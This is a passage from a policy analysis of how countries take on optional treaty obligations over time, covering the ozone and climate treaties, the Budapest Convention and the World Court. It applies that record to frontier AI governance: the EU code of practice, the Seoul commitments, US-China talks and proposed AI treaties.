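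Each of these moves required only a presidential decision, because the United States had never submitted the Paris Agreement to the Senate for approval. It did submit the Kigali Amendment, and in September 2022 the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour.

### Incentives or an easier problem

Admirers of the Montreal Protocol credit its design for its success, especially the trade limits and the fund. Sceptics answer that ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change. A few companies made the chemicals, they could profit from the replacements, and most consumers hardly noticed the change. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, steelworks and much else. Banning trade with non-parties in everything made with fossil fuels would stop most world trade.

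The costs also differ. WRI counted 41 developing countries that together put the cost of carrying out their new climate pledges at $2.8 trillion, almost 3,000 times the Multilateral Fund's current three-year budget. However, the pledges cover a longer period, and countries expect to pay some of the cost themselves.

Kigali helps separate the two explanations because HFCs contribute to climate change but do almost no damage to the ozone layer. If governments resisted all climate obligations, they should have resisted this one, yet Trump signed a law to phase down HFCs in December 2020, less than two months after the first withdrawal from Paris took effect. The United States was not yet bound by Kigali, so neither the amendment's duties nor its money can explain the law. American manufacturers had invested in newer refrigerants and lobbied for the law. For a rich country with companies like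 these, the better explanation seems to be that the problem was easier to solve.

China and India are better evidence for the incentives. Neither had a large industry ready to sell substitutes in 1990, and both joined only after richer countries had agreed to pay. The two explanations therefore fit different countries best, and the protocol probably needed both factors to get every government to join.

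More money alone wouldn't give the Paris Agreement a similar record. Many developing countries pledge extra cuts on condition that others help pay for them. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the UN estimates that the 154 pledges filed by August 2026 would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or by 9 per cent if countries met their conditional targets too. Scientists say that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60 per cent.

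### A slow ratchet or a record of existing policy

Defenders of the Paris Agreement can point to lower warming projections and slower emissions growth since 2015. According to the draft decision from the Türkiye summit, some earlier projections put warming above 4°C, compared with about 2.6°C now if countries carry out their plans. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since, according to UNEP's 2026 report. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions.

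Critics reply that governments promise what they were going to do anyway. This can be tested, at least roughly, by comparing the warming expected under the pledges with the warming expected under current policies. If the pledges only record existing policy, the two figures should be nearly the same. Climate Action Tracker now expects 2.6°C if countries meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 and 2.7°C under current policies. UNEP's gap is 0.2°C. (The two are not independent, because UNEP uses some of the group's data.)

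Part of this closeness comes from Climate Action Tracker's method, which uses a country's policies in place of its target when the target is weaker than what the policies will deliver. The rule is needed only because some governments have set such targets, which can't be driving the policies. WRI thinks China could beat its 2035 target because it is installing clean technology so quickly. The EU's declaration under the AI convention similarly restated existing law.

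A narrow gap could also mean that earlier pledges worked and policies caught up with them. The timing somewhat supports this explanation for the second round but not for the third. The International Energy Agency compared all three rounds in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026).

| Round of pledges | Implied yearly change in energy-related emissions |
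|---|---|
| First, 2016 | 0.6% growth |
| Second, around the 2021 Glasgow summit | About 1% decline |
| Third, due in 2025 | 0.4% growth, or 0.3% decline if countries meet their conditional targets |

The American exit accounts for some of the reversal, but Climate Action Tracker also finds that collective progress has stalled for five years, with gains in some countries offsetting losses in others. The pledges tightened substantially once, in the round around Glasgow, and have hardly moved since. A working ratchet would have produced a stronger record, but this one still counts against the view that pledges never go beyond existing policy.

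Better evidence would come from individual countries. Researchers would need to distinguish governments that passed stricter laws because a new pledge was due from those that acted because solar panels had become cheap. An earlier draft from the COP 31 Presidency asked every party to revisit and strengthen its pledge before the next global stocktake, in 2028. Researchers could start with any government that does so before its next pledge is due in 2030.

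## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the countries that first held back later accepted more in some of the six cases, but hardly any did in others. The table shows one optional obligation from each case, with separate rows for ozone and climate. It counts a later step as an upgrade only if the country already belonged to the treaty.

| Case and obligation | Form of choice | Uptake at the start and now | Upgrades | Downgrades | Pressure on those who stay out |
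|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI convention: applying its chapters to companies | Declaration, with no default | 1 of 1 party in 2026 | None | None | Reports to the other parties |
| Budapest Convention: having no reservations | Opt-out from a closed list | 50% in 2009, 57% in 2026 | 2 of 38 reserving parties dropped all their reservations | None (the treaty bars new reservations) | A duty to withdraw reservations when possible |
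| World Court: general jurisdiction | Opt-in declaration | 41% in 1955, 39% in 2026 | 19 long-standing UN members, 1990–2019 | At least 6 exits since 1974, and several narrower declarations | No right to sue under the clause |
| Conventional weapons: rules for civil wars | Opt-in amendment | 21 states in 2003, 90 (70%) in 2024 | About 67 of the 88 parties in 2001 | None | None |
| Nuclear inspection: Additional Protocol | Optional protocol | 18 countries in 2000, 146 in 2026 | About 100 countries | Iran stopped applying it twice | Some suppliers refuse sales |
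| Ozone: Beijing Amendment | Opt-in amendment | 70% in 2007, 100% in 2014 | All 57 holdouts of 2007 | None | A trade ban |
| Climate: pledges for 2035 | Self-written pledge | 7% at the 2025 deadline, 86% in November 2026 | 15 of 108 countries strengthened their 2030 targets | The United States left twice | Public reviews |

The AI convention can't count as a success or a failure yet, because it has one party and is not in force. In the climate row, the rise to 86 per cent reflects late filing more than ambition, because every party must file a pledge.

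That leaves six usable rows, too few to measure how much each of the seven candidate causes contributed. Comparing them can still show that a cause was not enough by itself, or that countries moved without it. These treaties are also well known and have good public records, so a random sample might look different.

### Three ways a treaty can seem to grow

The clearest sign of a ratchet is that existing parties accept further obligations. In the ozone case, every holdout eventually ratified. About three-quarters of the states that were parties to the weapons convention in 2001 accepted its extension to civil wars. Roughly two-thirds of the countries that could have added the Additional Protocol to an existing inspection agreement have done so. At the World Court, about one in six of the 110 UN members without a declaration in 1979 have since made one. Under the Budapest Convention, the figure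 is one in nineteen.

A treaty can also gain new parties while the obligations it offers stay the same. Most of the Budapest Convention's growth has happened this way. This growth is valuable because, for example, police in Kazakhstan will soon have to preserve evidence for investigators abroad, but it does not change the original holdouts' positions.

Willing states may instead negotiate a separate treaty, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. Governments write new environmental treaties more often than they revise old ones. According to *Treaty amendment procedures* (2024), they have concluded about 17 new agreements a year since 2010 and amended seven. Many of the new agreements may cover new subjects, so it is unclear how often states use one to bypass an older treaty.

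### The default and the list of exceptions

The default seems to strongly affect what countries accept when they join a treaty, judging by the World Court's opt-in and opt-out clauses. It explains much less of what they do afterwards. Every country eventually ratified the Beijing Amendment, even though a country that did nothing stayed outside it.

An opt-out clause may even make later upgrades rarer. Governments with no strong view accept the obligation on joining, so most of the remaining holdouts have a definite objection. Under an opt-in clause, the holdouts also include governments that never got round to accepting, which should be easier to persuade. This would help explain why parties to the Budapest Convention used only about one in eight of the reservations open to them and then kept nearly all of those. The convention has few upgrades partly because countries accepted so much at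 the start.

The Budapest Convention's closed list of permitted exceptions has prevented parties from adding more. States that accept the World Court's jurisdiction by declaration face no such limit, and several have narrowed their declarations. But a closed list gives parties no reason to drop the exceptions they already have. Allowing no exceptions at all can also lead countries to leave, as the five withdrawals from the Ottawa landmine ban suggest.

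### Rewards for accepting more

The Montreal Protocol has the best record in the table and the strongest incentives. It combined money for developing countries with a trade ban on non-parties. Nuclear cooperation deals influenced India and the United Arab Emirates in a similar way.

The World Court is the difficult case for this explanation. Only states that accept its general jurisdiction can use it to sue each other, yet 61 per cent of UN members have not accepted it. The right to sue comes with an equal risk of being sued, so many governments may not see it as a reward. Countries also opt in when there is no reward. Most parties to the weapons convention agreed to apply its rules in civil wars, though it offered them nothing for doing so.

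Larger studies also find that help with costs attracts countries. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each had features such as numerical targets or financial aid, counted its ratifications up to 2006, and adjusted for how long it had been open.

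| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Aid for developing countries | +648% |
| Aid for all parties | +79% |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Numerical targets | −30% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

On these estimates, a treaty with both numerical targets and aid for developing countries would attract about five times as many ratifications as an otherwise identical treaty with neither.

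The estimate for aid is probably too high. Negotiators are most likely to offer aid when they need developing countries to join, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully correct for this. They also recorded each feature as present or absent, so unobtrusive monitoring counts the same as intrusive inspection. They left out amendments, so their results cover joining a treaty but not accepting more of it later.

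Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa reviewed this study and others like it in *The Participation Dilemma* and concluded that stricter treaties deter countries from joining, but that aid and a minimum number of parties for entry into force can offset this. Findings on targets conflict. Leinaweaver analysed 55 agreements and found that precise targets attract ratifications, perhaps because they make the commitment more credible. Evidence on flexibility, the feature that matters most for opt-in clauses, is more limited. Von Stein found that flexible provisions made ratification easier, but studied only the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol.

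### Cheaper compliance

Governments accept obligations more readily once compliance costs less, as they did with CFCs and HFCs when companies had substitutes to sell. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that new technology, changing prices, domestic politics and new ideas had together done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement.

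The climate pledges don't fit this pattern well. Solar panels have become much cheaper, but the latest round of pledges was hardly stricter overall than the one before. Cheaper technology seems to have changed some governments' actions faster than their pledges. A government that expects to exceed its target may see little to gain from setting a stricter one.

A light burden doesn't guarantee acceptance either. The Additional Protocol is mostly paperwork for a country without a reactor, yet dozens of countries still haven't adopted it.

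### Scheduled reviews and voting rules

A scheduled review gives governments a date by which to reconsider. The climate pledges made around the 2021 Glasgow summit are the best evidence that this can work, but the same schedule did little for the next round. The nuclear treaty's review conferences have repeatedly ended without agreement, while countries have continued to accept the Additional Protocol.

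Voting rules affect which new obligations countries get the chance to accept. A two-thirds majority of the Montreal Protocol's parties can speed up existing cuts for everyone, but any member of the weapons convention can block a new protocol, as the talks on autonomous weapons showed.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires consensus, but its members still agreed to ban blinding lasers and to extend its rules to civil wars. An easier procedure also doesn't ensure that countries will accept the result. The Budapest Convention's second protocol avoided the unanimity rule for amendments, yet few countries have ratified it.

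Bernauer and colleagues found no significant link between unanimous voting and the number of ratifications, although governments might be expected to prefer treaties in which they hold a veto.

### A rival treaty outside

The Ottawa Convention shows how a second treaty can help. It let willing states ban landmines without leaving the weapons convention, and the military powers that rejected the ban still accepted that convention's stricter mine rules. Some may have done so to show that they too accepted limits, but they might have accepted the stricter rules even without the ban.

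Cluster munitions turned out differently. Some governments blocked a weaker protocol in the weapons convention because they feared it would undermine the separate ban, so the large military powers outside the ban were bound by neither.

In cybercrime, the newer UN treaty has looser rules on reservations than the Budapest Convention. It has not visibly drawn countries away from the older treaty, which is still gaining parties. But Azerbaijan, which belongs to the Budapest Convention, accepted a narrower offence of illegal access under the UN treaty, so a government can use a second treaty to take on narrower obligations as well as broader ones.

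There is little wider evidence on rivals. Bellelli and colleagues point out that all the studies they reviewed treat a country's decision on one treaty as independent of its decisions on others.

### Starting with a few countries or with many

Downs and colleagues argued in 1998 that a treaty should start with the countries willing to do the most and admit others as they become willing. Gilligan explains their reasoning with an example of eleven imaginary countries in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004).

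Suppose the eleven countries pollute the same sea. The cleanest releases 1 unit a year, the next 2, and so on up to 11, and each prefers its current level. Treaty members choose one shared limit by majority vote, which ends up at the level the middle member prefers. That is 6 units if all eleven join and 3 if only the five cleanest do. The totals below assume that no country pollutes more just because the limit allows it.

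| Who joins | Limit for each member | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 66 |
| All eleven at the start | 6 | 51 |
| Only the five cleanest | 3 | 63 |
| The five cleanest, then the other six at the same limit | 3 | 30 |

The small treaty is stricter but achieves much less at first. It does better only if the other six countries later accept the limit of 3. The case for starting small therefore depends on newcomers joining at the original level, as they have under the Budapest Convention.

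Gilligan replies that the problem arises only when every member must meet the same limit. In Gilligan's model, countries bargain over a separate limit for each member. Admitting a reluctant country then doesn't loosen anyone else's limit, and leaving it out only loses the cuts it would have agreed to make. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols both allowed members different limits. The Montreal Protocol also had broad coverage from the start, because its first members accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption.

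Opt-in clauses all let members accept different obligations. One weakness, seen in the weapons convention, is that reluctant countries can still block new protocols they would be free not to join. Letting members start with different obligations also gives reluctant ones no particular reason to accept more later.

Newer work suggests that timing matters. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups struggle to agree on deep cooperation in an initial trade agreement because their preferences differ, but expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a small coalition can grow large over time. In that model, narrow agreements tend to be deep and last longer, while broad ones are shallow and short-lived.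 The weapons convention does not fit this pattern well, since it is broad and fairly shallow but more than forty years old, though the model concerns public goods such as climate protection.

### Why countries accept less

Upgrades outnumber downgrades wherever the table records both. But the downgrades often involved countries that were very important to the problem, such as Iran on nuclear inspection and the United States on climate.

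Domestic politics may explain some of these differences. Nzelibe's *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2018) argues that a treaty adopted without domestic opposition is easier to abandon because no organised group has a strong interest in defending it. Investment treaties often passed through legislatures with little opposition, and some governments left them after losing cases. Trade agreements passed only after long struggles and have survived many unfavourable rulings.

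The Paris Agreement fits this account, since American presidents joined and left it without needing a Senate vote. The Kigali Amendment should be harder for the United States to abandon, because manufacturers have invested in the change it requires. The landmine withdrawals fit less well. A large international campaign had fought for the ban, but the governments that left judged the threat from Russia more important.

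The penalty for using an exception also affects how well a treaty works. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two countries that trade with each other and face unpredictable pressure at home to protect their industries. In the model, if there is no penalty for suspending an obligation, governments do it all the time and the treaty achieves little. If the penalty is too high, they abandon the treaty when the pressure is severe. The best arrangement in the model imposes a moderate penalty and lets the country return to full cooperation afterwards. World trade rules have worked roughly like this, because a country that temporarily protects an industry must compensate the exporters it harms or face equivalent retaliation.

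Few of the treaties compared here allow exceptions on moderately demanding conditions. A party to the Budapest Convention can keep a reservation for decades without giving up anything in return, while the Ottawa Convention allows no exceptions at all. Helfer counts non-compliance among the informal ways states give themselves flexibility. Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention, which the treaty's text does not provide for, looks like an example.

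### Countries that were already complying

A country may accept a rule it already follows, in which case its formal commitments change but its behavior does not. Downs and colleagues raised this problem in 1996 in response to researchers who had concluded that enforcement hardly matters because states usually keep their treaty promises. They argued that governments choose which treaties to write, so good compliance may only mean that the treaties require little. They compared the mistake to deciding that school orchestras don't need rehearsals because those that rehearse less play no more wrong notes, when those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

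"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) proposed judging a treaty's depth by how far it makes countries depart from what they would otherwise have done. By that standard the original Montreal Protocol looked modest, since most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before its ratification. The criticism is less convincing for the later amendments, and for China and India, which joined only after richer countries had agreed to pay.

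Deeper treaties give countries more reason to cheat. In the article's numerical example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. They can sustain a 5 per cent reduction if each threatens to retaliate for two periods, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a reduction of much more than 37 per cent.

Between 1954 and 1978, oil tankers discharged far more oil than international rules allowed. New rules then required separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

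Most of the upgrades in the six cases may have attracted mainly states that were already inclined to comply. Many governments that accepted the weapons convention's rules for civil wars had already accepted similar ones, and most countries with the Additional Protocol had already decided against nuclear weapons. The negotiators' choices create a further complication, similar to the one with the World Court's opt-in clauses, because states design treaties to fit the problem they face, as Koremenos argues.

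Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing a country's conduct before and after it accepts an obligation, and by comparing that conduct with that of similar countries that did not accept it. South Korea's disclosure of its uranium experiments soon after it brought the Additional Protocol into force is the strongest single example of evidence that acceptance can affect conduct.

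## What the record implies for frontier AI agreements

Companies and governments have made several arrangements for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems. None is a treaty, but each leaves participants some choice over what they accept. They give an early indication of whether the patterns in older treaties will carry over.

### The EU's code of practice

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them and respect copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

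A company can choose how to show that it complies. The simplest way is to sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company may sign at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and one that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* looked like this in September 2026:

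| What the company signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Safety and security only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

Some 26 companies had signed the European Commission's AI code by 1 August 2025, three weeks after its publication, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list has since shrunk, but all the large companies Euronews named are still on it, so the companies that left seem to be small. Meta refused to sign from the start. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025).

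Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice weakens the EU's rules less than a similar refusal would weaken most treaties, because the AI Act still binds Meta and only the way it proves compliance changes. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Council of Europe's AI convention also gives parties a choice while setting a minimum duty, but the EU can enforce its rules by fining a company or taking its model off the market.

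The Commission could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code, for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and what the companies had changed since.

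Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament, who complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where the material Iraq declared was in order.

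### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments leave companies more freedom by letting each choose its own risk thresholds. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, made the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

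In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an independent evaluation group, counted twelve of the twenty companies as having published frameworks the month after the Paris deadline. xAI's was a draft, and the company missed its own May deadline for a final version, which it published in August.

A company can also meet its commitment to publish a framework by publishing a weak one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. The criteria are stricter than anything the companies signed, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment.

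Some companies have since loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would help little if others carried on. These changes are effectively downgrades, and no depositary records them. Both companies cited competitors, so a developer that accepts no limits can lead others to loosen theirs.

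### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The United States and China have gone less far, although their presidents met three times in 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the summaries that each government published after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. The American summary calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one calls it AI, but they otherwise nearly match. The two countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, which is to meet again by November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents.

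Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to warrant using the channel. Two months later, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

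The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Most of what officials and reporters have described since then is not in any published agreement.

| Subject | Where it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments' September summaries | Written, with no agenda |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September summaries | Written, with no definition of an incident |
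| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | A speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 10 November | An American expectation |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports from Shenzhen | No published terms |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent on television, 20 November | Spoken |

The speech is in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and the phrase about guardrails comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The last item would matter most if it were firm. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that both presidents had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", but it cites only his interview with CNBC and no written text. Xinhua's *Xi meets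 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked more generally for AI to remain under human control.

On the same day, Trump told the other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So neither country has anything to opt into yet. The channel could still be useful, since an early warning about a runaway system is worth having whatever its legal status. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

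### Scope clauses in proposed treaties

Researchers have drafted agreements that would bind states much more tightly. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and suggests a new, milder treaty that would allow development to continue under supervision.

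| | MIRI draft | Scholefield, Martin and Barten |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone in a member state who trains a large model or runs more than a small cluster of AI chips | Developers whose models exceed a computing threshold |
| Main rule | No training above 10^24 operations, and monitoring from 10^22 | Audits of models, security and management |
| Who decides | A technical body set up by the agreement | A network of national AI safety institutes, which could pause development |
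| How scope changes | The technical body revises the thresholds | Thresholds and audits adapt as research advances |
| Outsiders | No AI chips, and possible sabotage or force against dangerous projects | Incentives to join |

MIRI would ban training above a compute limit one-tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Crossing the EU's threshold only triggers extra duties. MIRI's limit is also roughly a twentieth of the compute that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

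Neither proposal lets a government join while leaving out its companies. A computing threshold covers ministries, start-ups and armies unless the drafters add an exception, and outsiders can in principle check compliance by counting chips and measuring electricity use. But the threshold is a crude guide to danger. A small model trained on the wrong data may be more hazardous than a large one, and a developer can improve a finished model with methods that use little extra training.

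The treatment of non-members is the most contentious part of MIRI's draft. A member could first deny chips to a state that never consented to the agreement and, as a last resort, destroy its hardware. MIRI considers this necessary because it believes that one superintelligent system could kill everyone. A government that doubts this would see the provision as a threat of war over a data centre. Even a government that agrees might worry that members would misjudge a civilian project. It would also be hard to threaten nuclear-armed states credibly.

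An earlier plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023), has a less violent penalty. It proposed an international body that would certify whole countries. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips. These restrictions resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, but the plan leaves out military AI.

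### Eighty per cent of states and forty per cent of computing power

Uptake counts every state equally, which can badly mislead where a few countries host most of an activity. Suppose five states host 60, 25, 10, 3 and 2 per cent of the world's frontier computing power, and an agreement lets each of them opt in to safety rules for its private developers. If all but the largest host opt in, uptake is 80 per cent, but coverage, the share of computing power under the rules, is 40 per cent.

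How serious incomplete coverage is depends on the harm. Some harms grow with use. If AI-enabled fraud is proportional to computing power, and the rules halve it where they apply, then covering 40 per cent of computing power prevents 20 per cent of the fraud. Each additional state that joins prevents a little more, much as each factory that stopped making CFCs helped the ozone layer.

Other harms can come from a single source. If building a model that can design a pandemic virus takes at least 5 per cent of the world's frontier computing power, A, B and C could each build one, but the other two could not.

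| Who opts in | Uptake | Coverage | Fraud prevented | Uncovered states that could build the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D and E | 80% | 40% | 20% | A |
| A only | 20% | 60% | 30% | B and C |
| A and B | 40% | 85% | 42.5% | C |
| A, B and C | 60% | 95% | 47.5% | None |
| All five | 100% | 100% | 50% | None |

D and E raise uptake by 40 percentage points but do nothing about the risk from the virus. C matters a great deal to that risk, even when coverage without C is already 85 per cent.

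Partial coverage can still reduce a risk of this kind if disaster is a matter of chance. Suppose the developers in each of A, B and C have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing one, which the rules would cut to 1 per cent. With no agreement, the chance of at least one disaster is about 27 per cent. It falls to 12 per cent with B and C covered, and to 3 per cent with all three covered. An agreement without A therefore helps, but it cannot bring the risk below 10 per cent, however many others join. If A's developers are certain to build and release the model, B and C gain almost nothing by accepting the rules.

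Coverage can also shrink without any downgrade. If companies in B move a quarter of B's computing power to A to escape the rules, coverage drops from 40 to about 34 per cent, while uptake stays at 80 per cent. If A's developers publish their models for anyone to download, people in all five states can use them.

The real distribution is, if anything, more lopsided. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the data covered only a fraction of the world's machines. An agreement between those two countries would include 1 per cent of UN members and cover about 90 per cent of computing performance, while one among all the other members would have almost complete uptake but cover only about 10 per cent.

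### Opt-outs, fixed cores and expiry dates

Changing the default from opt-in to opt-out is the easiest improvement to make, but for frontier AI it is probably one of the weakest. Defaults work best on governments with no strong view, and a government that hosts a large AI industry will almost certainly have one. In the example, an opt-out clause would most likely bring in D and E, which would raise coverage only slightly. A would have to refuse in public, though, which would give its critics something to cite.

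A fixed core of duties would do more than an opt-in scope clause. Every party would accept, without reservations, a few duties covering all developers above a threshold, including private ones. The core might require these developers to register large training runs, report serious incidents and let outsiders test a model before release. Each government could then choose whether to accept more, such as limits on what developers may build. The EU already combines a mandatory law with a voluntary code.

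The EU could impose its law because companies want access to its customers. A treaty has no such leverage over a state that stays out, so some states may not join if the core covers private developers. Several governments reportedly threatened to stay out of the AI convention for this reason. A smaller core drives away fewer states. Incident reports and pre-release testing are also subjects on which American officials already say they want to exchange information with China, though an exchange between governments does not bind companies.

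Expiry dates address a different weakness, that exceptions can last indefinitely by default. Parties to the Budapest Convention have kept nearly all their reservations, partly because keeping one takes no effort. By contrast, Article 124 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court let a country that joined refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for its first seven years only. France and Colombia were the only countries to use it. France gave up its exception early, in 2008, Colombia's expired the next year, and both stayed in the court.

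A softer version lets parties renew their reservations. Under the Council of Europe's 1999 Criminal Law Convention on Corruption, a reservation lapses after three years unless the government extends it, and the government has to explain its reasons again each time.

A government might leave the whole agreement rather than give up its exception when it expires. Two countries are far too few to show that this won't happen, and neither had as much at stake as a country whose companies lead the world in AI. A fixed expiry date also requires negotiators to guess how fast the technology will move. For frontier AI, seven years would be far too long. One or two years, with renewal only after a published justification, seems more sensible.

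### Chips, markets and a small first group

The ozone treaty worked best when membership determined who could trade. Governments could similarly reserve advanced chips, access to their markets or confidential test results for countries that bring their private developers under the agreement. The benefit has to depend on that coverage, because if it came with membership alone, a country could join, leave its companies out and still receive it.

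This would work on countries that import chips and models, such as C, D and E in the example. It is much less likely to work on the largest host, which may make or control the chips itself. The leverage can also weaken. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy, as it tried to build its own supply. Bessent also thought China was probably many years behind, so the threat may still have some force. But the more often Washington restricts chips for competitive reasons, the less Beijing will believe that signing an agreement would end the restrictions, and the incentive depends on that belief.

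A trade ban would also hurt poor countries that have no frontier developers and only want to use the technology. The Montreal Protocol paired its ban with funding and extra time for developing countries. An AI agreement could offer subsidised computing power and help with testing. This might well be popular, but it would do far more to increase the number of members than the share of frontier development the agreement covers.

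An agreement that starts with a small group of countries doesn't have to wait for everyone to join. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway lead a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety, with the support of twenty other countries and the EU. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The United States opposes international regulation, and Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax".

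A group of this kind could agree on testing standards, share incident reports and have something ready if a later American government changes its mind. There is some basis for this hope. According to Uuk, the EU renewed its push for a global pact after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress partly because of worries about AI. Until then, the group would cover little of the frontier. The case for starting with the keenest countries depends on others having time to join later and on the keenest countries being among those causing the problem. The second condition is far from being met for AI.

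The small group with the highest coverage is the United States and China. They also have the most to gain from getting ahead of each other, so they would demand far more verification than Finland and Norway need.

### The case for loose terms

A strict treaty can still be less useful than a loose one if its strictness keeps out the countries that matter most. If A would accept incident reports but refuse inspections, demanding inspections would leave 60 per cent of computing power under no rules. If the treaty required only reports, the other countries would at least learn of an accident. The weapons convention's landmine rules are a fair precedent, because they bind large military powers that have never joined the landmine ban.

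Flexibility also has a technical justification. Nobody yet knows which tests reliably reveal a dangerous model, and a treaty that locked in today's tests could force companies to keep running useless ones. The United States makes a similar point about autonomous weapons. This argument is partly self-interested, but it could still be right.

The clearest warning comes from the AI convention, whose negotiators loosened the rules on companies to keep reluctant governments in the talks. None of those governments has ratified. A concession is easier to defend if it takes effect only when the country that asked for it becomes a party. For instance, drafters could offer states that host more than a tenth of frontier computing power a short exception that begins on the day they ratify. Smaller members would dislike the unequal treatment. Other states have resented the special status that the nuclear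 treaty gave five states in 1968 ever since.

### Years to upgrade, months to change

Most countries that did accept further obligations under older treaties took years to do so. Iceland took almost six years to withdraw its reservation under the Budapest Convention. It took 15 years for every party to the ozone treaty to accept the Beijing Amendment, a delay that was tolerable for refrigerants but may not be for frontier AI.

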